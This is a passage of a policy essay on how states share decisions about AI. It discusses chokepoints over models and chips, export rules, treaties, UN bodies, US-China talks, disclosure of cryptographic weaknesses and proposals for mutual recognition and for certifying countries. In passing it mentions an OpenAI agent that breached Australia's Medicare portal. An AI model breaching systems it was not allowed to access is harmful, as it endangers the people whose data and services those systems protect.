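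After Europe committed to building Galileo, it negotiated with the United States. Under a 2004 agreement, the Europeans changed the design of some Galileo signals so that American forces could jam them in a war without jamming their own. In return, they got a civilian signal compatible with GPS. The United States had already stopped degrading its civilian signal, and in 2007 it announced that future GPS satellites would not be able to degrade it. As an ally building an alternative, Europe got more say over the technology than an ally that simply depended on it.

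Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, more than fourteen years after its approval. The delay mattered little because satellite navigation changes slowly, and a system designed in 2002 was still useful in 2016. A frontier model that took a country fourteen years to build would be far out of date by the time it was finished. The country would also have to keep spending to keep up, whereas a navigation satellite lasts a decade or more.

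GPS and AI also differ in how precisely a government can withhold them. GPS satellites broadcast to anyone with a receiver, so the American military cannot easily deny the civilian signal to one French airline, whereas an AI company can close one customer's account. A producer state can therefore use AI to put pressure on a single country with much less harm to everyone else, as long as the company knows who its customers are.

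### Chokepoints and the incentive to leave

"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how states can gain power from global networks. Many of these networks have a few hubs that most traffic passes through, because each new user gains by joining a hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and deny others the use of it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub.

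Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government obtained SWIFT's records to look for terrorist financing. In 2018, after withdrawing from the nuclear agreement with Iran, the US pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. SWIFT did so, although the EU still supported the agreement.

The provider of a hosted model is a hub in this sense. Anthropic's detection of the 2025 espionage campaign resembles the panopticon effect, and the June order used the chokepoint effect. Downloaded weights have no such hub. Chips have several hubs in different countries, including Nvidia in California, TSMC in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States can control the supply only if the foreign companies obey it or their governments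 help.

Farrell and Newman also argue that using a chokepoint gives other states a reason to find a way round it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country could maintain a domestic alternative to American models for £100 million a year, and that suddenly losing access to them would cost it £2 billion. The alternative is worth paying for if the chance of losing access in any year is more than 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of £2 billion is £100 million. Officials who put the chance at 2 per cent would expect to lose £40 million a year and would keep relying on the American models. If an order like the one in June raised their estimate to 8 per cent, the expected loss would rise to £160 million a year and they would build the alternative.

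Once other countries have built alternatives to American AI, a later American order will do them less damage. It may also protect them less well from a dangerous model, because more of their hospitals and companies will be using models that Washington cannot switch off. A government that wants to keep a chokepoint for real emergencies therefore has a selfish reason to use it rarely and to give credible assurances about when it will do so.

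Countries often find it hard to stop relying on American systems. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran through channels the United States could not block. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023, mainly because European companies cared more about their American business. Most countries could not replace American chips at a price they would accept. The incentive to switch is strongest where an alternative already exists, which is currently the case for AI models but not for chips.

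### Needing partners and owing them a say

Producer states need partners for many of their controls to work, but that does not show that they owe those partners anything. A restaurant that needs fish must offer a price the fishmonger will accept, but the fishmonger has no right to help decide the menu. A government can also owe something to people whose help it does not need. If it recklessly permits a dangerous model and criminals use it to attack a Kenyan hospital, the government wrongs the hospital's patients, even though Kenya could not have helped it enforce any controls.

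The need for partners can still lead to an obligation, through the ways in which a producer state gets foreign companies to comply:

1. Controls on chips or models work for long only if companies in other countries follow them.
2. A producer state can ask those countries' governments to impose the controls, or it can order the companies to comply itself.
3. If it asks, the governments can refuse, or agree only in return for a say in what the controls cover and when they end.
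4. If it orders the companies to comply, it threatens people abroad with punishment, and it owes a justification to those it threatens, which includes hearing them.
5. So it must either bargain with its partners or hear the people it commands.

The third step creates an obligation only once the governments have made an agreement, so people who think all obligations come from agreements can accept it. The fourth step does not depend on any agreement. Unlike British hospitals in June, the owner of the data centre in Johor can say that the United States has coerced them. Under the November rule, the owner must get permission from Washington to serve a customer in Malaysia or face penalties.

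The foreign direct product rule should also worry people who think that each state decides for itself, because it is harder to defend on that principle than the June order. They can defend a government that withholds its own country's models, since other countries remain free to make their own rules. But when a foreign government restricts whom a Malaysian company may serve in Malaysia, it makes a decision that they would normally leave to Malaysia.

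A defender can answer that nobody made the company buy American technology. If a seller may refuse to sell a chip, it may presumably sell it on condition that the buyer does not use it for certain customers. This answer is reasonable when the buyer knew the condition beforehand, but much weaker when the government adds the condition after the sale, as it did in 2020 for TSMC's machines and in 2026 for data centres already serving Chinese companies. If the buyer had known, it might have chosen another supplier or not built the data centre.

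The argument supports a hearing rather than a veto. BIS is accepting public comments on the November rule until January 2027, and the Malaysian company can submit one. But the rule took effect the day it was published, and the company may have to stop serving its customers a few weeks after the comment period closes. BIS had some reason not to announce the rule months in advance, since Chinese companies were already hurrying to reserve capacity. It could still have consulted the Malaysian government in confidence, and it could treat a Malaysian data centre like an American one that takes the same precautions against diversion.

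This argument does not support a claim by a country whose companies a producer state neither needs nor commands. If Kenya cannot buy enough chips, it has no cooperation to withhold and nobody has threatened it, so any claim it has must rest on other grounds, such as domination or the duty to consider outsiders. China's position is different. The United States needs Chinese developers to stop publishing weights if its own restrictions on models are to last more than a few months, but it cannot order them to, so it has to offer Beijing something in return.

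## Which decisions states have agreed to share, and which they keep

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but they have made no public deal about open-weight models. Other states have signed a treaty on AI and human rights, and the United Nations has created two new bodies. None of these agreements would have obliged the United States to warn anyone before the June order.

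### A treaty that exempts national security

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. China took no part in the drafting. States that join must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, assess the risks, and give people a remedy if an AI system violates their rights. For private companies, a state may apply these rules directly or take "other appropriate measures", which gives it wide discretion over how to regulate them.

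The treaty required five ratifications to take effect. The Biden administration signed it, but a signature alone does not oblige a state to carry out a treaty.

A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though it must still respect other international law. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use. Lutnick gave national security as the basis for the June order, so the United States could have claimed the national security exemption if it had ratified the treaty.

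The treaty mainly contains the most demanding of the four duties, to accept joint rules, but those rules mostly cover how governments treat people at home. Members must also exchange information about AI's effects on human rights. This is a weak duty to notify, since it sets no deadline and doesn't require them to consult anyone before a decision. They must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and any member can leave with about three months' notice.

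### Two UN bodies and a summit declaration

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write an annual report on AI's risks and benefits. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may not recommend particular policies, and neither body deals with military AI. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against.

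The panel could help governments consider outsiders' interests, because officials in Washington can hardly weigh effects that nobody has measured. The Dialogue gives small countries a place to speak, but governments do not have to bring decisions there before making them, so it creates no duty to consult.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. It includes a voluntary charter on access to AI resources. The declaration comes closest to the mildest duty, to take outsiders' interests into account, but it is only a political promise. Four months later, the American government withdrew two models worldwide without breaking that promise.

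### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The governments then published similar accounts of what they had settled, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They said they had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and would create a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

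The channel falls under the duty to notify and consult, but the published sentences do not define an incident or specify when either side must report one. A channel between two governments also does not help other countries that need to be notified, such as Australia when OpenAI's agent breached its Medicare portal in June.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree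 on human control of military SI* (November 2026). If the two governments wrote it down, it would be a joint rule on a very important subject, but for now each can interpret it as it likes.

### Who heard about the weak cryptography

In recent months, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

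In its own announcement on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. The official American standards for it do not share the weaknesses. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and said that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA".

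The American government therefore heard first and secretly told Britain, while the public got advice without an explanation. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

Withholding the method is easy to defend, because the method would help attackers and most people don't need it. A hospital in Nairobi can install an update without understanding the mathematics. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get this protection without doing anything.

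The choice of whom to tell is harder to defend. A government with thousands of old systems needs to know which algorithms are weak so that it can decide which systems to replace first. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". If he is right, the most likely attackers are other governments, and the states that know most about the weaknesses are best placed to use them against states that do not know about them. Nobody has shown that the United States has done so, but a government has a conflict of interest when it decides whom to warn about a flaw that its own spies could exploit. Since the companies will not publish the dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the US government waited before warning anyone.

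The case also weakens the excuse that warning Britain before the June order might have tipped off attackers. If the United States could trust Britain with a weakness in the internet's cryptography, it could probably have trusted Britain with news of a jailbreak. It may have treated the two differently out of habit, since its intelligence agencies have shared secrets with Britain's for decades, but the Commerce Department has no similar arrangement for AI models.

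The US may now be making other decisions without foreign governments' knowledge, and those governments can't ask for a hearing about a model they don't know exists. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of these models.

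### Four tests for joint rules

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a way to decide which matters states should handle together. They use four factors, which can be put as questions:

1. Does the matter have effects across borders?
2. Could companies escape a national rule by moving to a country with a looser one?
3. Do some countries lack the staff, money or equipment to govern it alone?
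4. Would incompatible national rules obstruct trade or make safety measures less effective?

The paper applied these tests to nine areas of policy. The case for joint rules was strong in five: overseeing companies that rent out computing power, marking where content came from, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, and setting procedures for managing risk. It was weak or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, chip distribution and reducing bias. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the paper, recommends national rules for those four, or at least less international ones.

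The tests identify where states would gain from acting together, but not what they owe one another. For example, all countries would gain from using the same electrical plug, but a country that uses a different one does not wrong the others. The first test also does not distinguish harming people abroad from withholding a benefit from them. The table below therefore adds that distinction to the four tests, along with whether a government can reverse its decision.

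| Decision | Where it belongs | Main reason | Strongest dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities | Joint rules on tests and safeguards | The harm can reach any country, and nobody can recall downloaded weights | Strict rules could deprive poorer countries of the open-weight models they rely on |
| Suddenly withdrawing access | Notice and consultation | Users abroad may lose an essential service, but a dangerous model may have to go at once | A government that only has to listen can still use withdrawal as a threat |
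| Exporting chips | National choice, with consultation when a rule binds foreign companies | Sellers and restricted buyers want opposite things | Chips leak through third countries, so only a wide treaty can control them |
| Reporting incidents | Joint rules | Victims cannot respond to a breach they have not heard of | Companies will hide more if their reports could reach rivals or attackers |
| Deciding what AI systems may say or show | National choice, with a shared technical standard for marking AI-made content | Countries disagree deeply about free speech | Fake videos made in one country can disrupt an election in another |
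| Using AI in public services | National choice | The effects fall mostly on residents | Some governments use AI to abuse residents who cannot vote them out |

The decision to release a dangerous model meets all four criteria for sharing. The model can hurt people in any country, its developer could move to a country with laxer rules, few governments can test a frontier model, and a test that every market accepted would save developers from repeating it in each one. States could agree on a minimum set of tests and the safeguards that each result requires, and the producer state would apply them.

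States would find it difficult to agree on the pass mark. British officials might fail Kimi K3 because it succeeded in one of ten simulated attacks, while a country that runs its tax office on Chinese open-weight models might accept that risk for the sake of independence. States could compromise by restricting only models clearly more dangerous than those anyone can already download. BIS made a similar distinction in its 2025 rule on model weights.

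Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes taking chips out of national control through a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and entering it in a registry. The nuclear treaty promised states without weapons help with civilian nuclear power in return for inspections. A chip treaty would similarly have to guarantee supplies to countries that let inspectors check how they use the chips, which would be a better offer than most countries get now. But China would be unlikely to sign a treaty that made its present disadvantage permanent, and the United States has shown little wish to give up its advantage.

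*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a worldwide network for tracing AI-generated material, with shared databases, so that a newspaper in Lagos could check a video made in Seoul. It also proposes joint investigations and standard procedures for collecting evidence, along the lines of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. A government that bans satire could use this cooperation to ask another government to identify a satirist. States could reduce this risk by helping only when the act is a crime in both countries, as many extradition treaties require.

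The treaty on human rights does not fit the table well. Its firmest rules concern public services, which the tests leave mostly to national choice, and it exempts the national security decisions that can do the most harm abroad. The mismatch arises partly because states sometimes make joint rules to protect people from their own governments, even if nothing crosses a border, and none of the four questions covers that purpose.

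Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) questions whether countries need the same rules, arguing that different institutions can achieve similar results. For instance, the EU tries to reduce bias in AI through legal requirements, while the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations use voluntary standards and notices to users. Like the argument for national experiments, this is persuasive about hiring software but not about dangerous open-weight releases. United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* warns of a race to the bottom if nobody coordinates the different rules.

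### Assurances that access will continue

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate standing assurances about frontier models, like those countries already have for energy and defence supplies. The assurances they list are published criteria for restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. They also want American AI export packages to include enforceable guarantees of continuity.

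A producer state would give up the least by publishing its criteria for withdrawing a model, but the value of this proposal depends almost entirely on the wording. A useful criterion might be that officials will withdraw a model only if it lets people do serious damage that they could not do with models already available. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, the June order would not have met this criterion. A criterion such as "where national security requires" would have allowed the order, and would allow nearly anything else.

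Advance consultation adds the procedural duties that Benvenisti defends. It would work better with criteria for the decision, because an ally that knows the criteria can send relevant evidence.

Exemptions for allied defenders would address the worst feature of the June order, which took a tool away from people protecting hospitals and power grids. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers build ways to keep serving national cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries when everyone else loses access. The developer would have to identify these users in advance, which Anthropic could not do on 12 June. Each extra organisation gives attackers another place to steal a login. Giving a few hundred vetted teams access seems a reasonable risk for a model with a known jailbreak, but perhaps not for one that can break widely used cryptography.

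Guarantees of continued access would do the most for allies and are the hardest to enforce. The International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after an Arab oil embargo, offers a working example. Its members must hold emergency stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports, and they agreed to share supplies in a severe shortage. Because they already hold the oil, they do not have to trust an exporter's promise. The nearest equivalent for AI is an open-weight model kept at home as a backup. A producer state could also let an allied government hold a copy of an older closed model for emergencies, though the developer would worry about theft.

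Allies should also expect conditions on their access to AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. An ally that signs a similar deal keeps the models its hospitals use running but loses some of its freedom in foreign policy, which Pettit would want an agreement to protect. A better agreement would only set conditions on how the ally handles the model, such as keeping it secure and reporting misuse.

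The United States restored access within three weeks and its companies want foreign customers, so a sceptic may think all this unnecessary. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. The November rule on data centres partly supports them, since the same bureau was still willing to act first and take comments afterwards, but it is not evidence that Washington intends to cut off its allies' hospitals.

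### Accepting one another's tests

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's inspections or certificates instead of repeating them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists it as one way to make national rules work together. *Closing the gaps in AI interoperability*, from Tech Policy Press, recommends it because it lets countries cooperate without adopting identical rules.

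Since 2019 the EU and the United States have relied on each other's inspections of factories that make most human medicines, but each still decides which medicines go on sale. Britain and the United States could similarly share evidence from safety tests of frontier models while each decides which models to allow. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 was a step in that direction.

If ten countries each tested the same five models, they would run fifty sets of tests. With full mutual recognition they would need only five, but they would also share one another's mistakes. If a testing institute misses a dangerous ability in one model out of five, every country that relies on it misses that ability too. Two institutes with that error rate, working independently, would both miss it in only one model out of 25. For the most dangerous abilities, it is therefore worth having two institutes test each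 model, but having all ten countries do so would be wasteful.

Tech Policy Press' *The EU's real AI leverage* notes that states with industrial ambitions in AI may prefer domestic testing systems, even at higher cost, because testing builds local skill. *Position* (2026) argues for technical standards that describe an AI system's risks in a form computers can read, so that each country can apply its own law to the same description. It warns that such standards can shut out companies from poorer countries unless they are open and cheap to comply with.

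### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a stronger arrangement. A new International AI Organization would certify countries after checking that their regulators meet minimum safety standards for frontier AI. National regulators would continue to deal with companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

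Aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether other countries' regulators meet them. In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India's rating, and Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until India regained it in April 2015. The FAA did not have to inspect every Indian plane or take over India's regulator to do this.

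A common problem with sanctions is that each country hopes others will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker while it keeps trading itself. Trager and colleagues offer a clever solution, which is to make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept importing from an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. Their design also protects developers' secrets better than international inspections would, because national officials do the inspecting.

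The threat of an import ban would work much better against small countries than against the two that matter most. If the United States refused to apply for a certificate, the EU would have to ban a large share of the software its companies use, and it would more likely abandon the rule. A Kenyan exporter could not expect the same leniency. The Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body that Trager and colleagues use as one of their models, shows how much this kind of pressure can hurt. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that when the task force puts a country on its "grey list", capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

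An import ban is also a weak defence against attackers, who can download a model without buying any goods. The proposal leaves out AI that governments build for their armies and spies, and its standards concern safety rather than access. States could address access by requiring a certified producer to publish its criteria for withdrawing models and to notify other members when it withdraws one.

### Outside the club

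Most of these proposals would begin with a group of friendly countries. The G7's scheme for trusted partners started with seven states, home to about a tenth of the world's people. The International Energy Agency admitted only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so India and China remained outside its sharing arrangement as they became two of the largest oil importers.

The UN bodies have the opposite problem. They are open to almost every state but control none of the decisions in the table.

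A club can help people outside it. When a British team with a frontier model finds a flaw in widely used software, a Kenyan hospital that installs the repair is safer too. But the club doesn't protect the hospital's unusual systems, and criminals who find British hospitals harder to attack may turn to Kenyan ones. Members could also agree to permit a release when they have prepared for it but outsiders have not.

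Trager and colleagues try to avoid this by giving countries without frontier developers seats on the organisation's board. The organisation could also monitor companies for states that cannot afford to do it themselves. The proposal would still allow a few countries to start without the others if necessary, and Trager and colleagues point out that this possibility might push the others towards a wider agreement. A poor country could see that as an instruction to accept the founders' terms or be left out.

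Members of any club could easily give outsiders the published criteria, fixes for common software, and a warning when an incident affects them. Members should warn any country whose people are in danger, whether or not it is an ally. If the Medicare breach had happened in Kenya, Kenyan officials would have needed the news as much as Australian officials did.

The membership of such clubs can change. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that lasting international rules tend to follow a disaster, as nuclear safety agreements followed Chernobyl, and that they work best when they build on existing institutions. Countries outside those institutions when a disaster comes may have no part in writing the rules, but a disaster can also lead to new members being admitted. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments replaced a forum that the G7 had founded with the Financial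 Stability Board, and gave seats to China, India and Brazil. South Africa is still the Board's only African member, though Kenya takes part through a regional consultative group.
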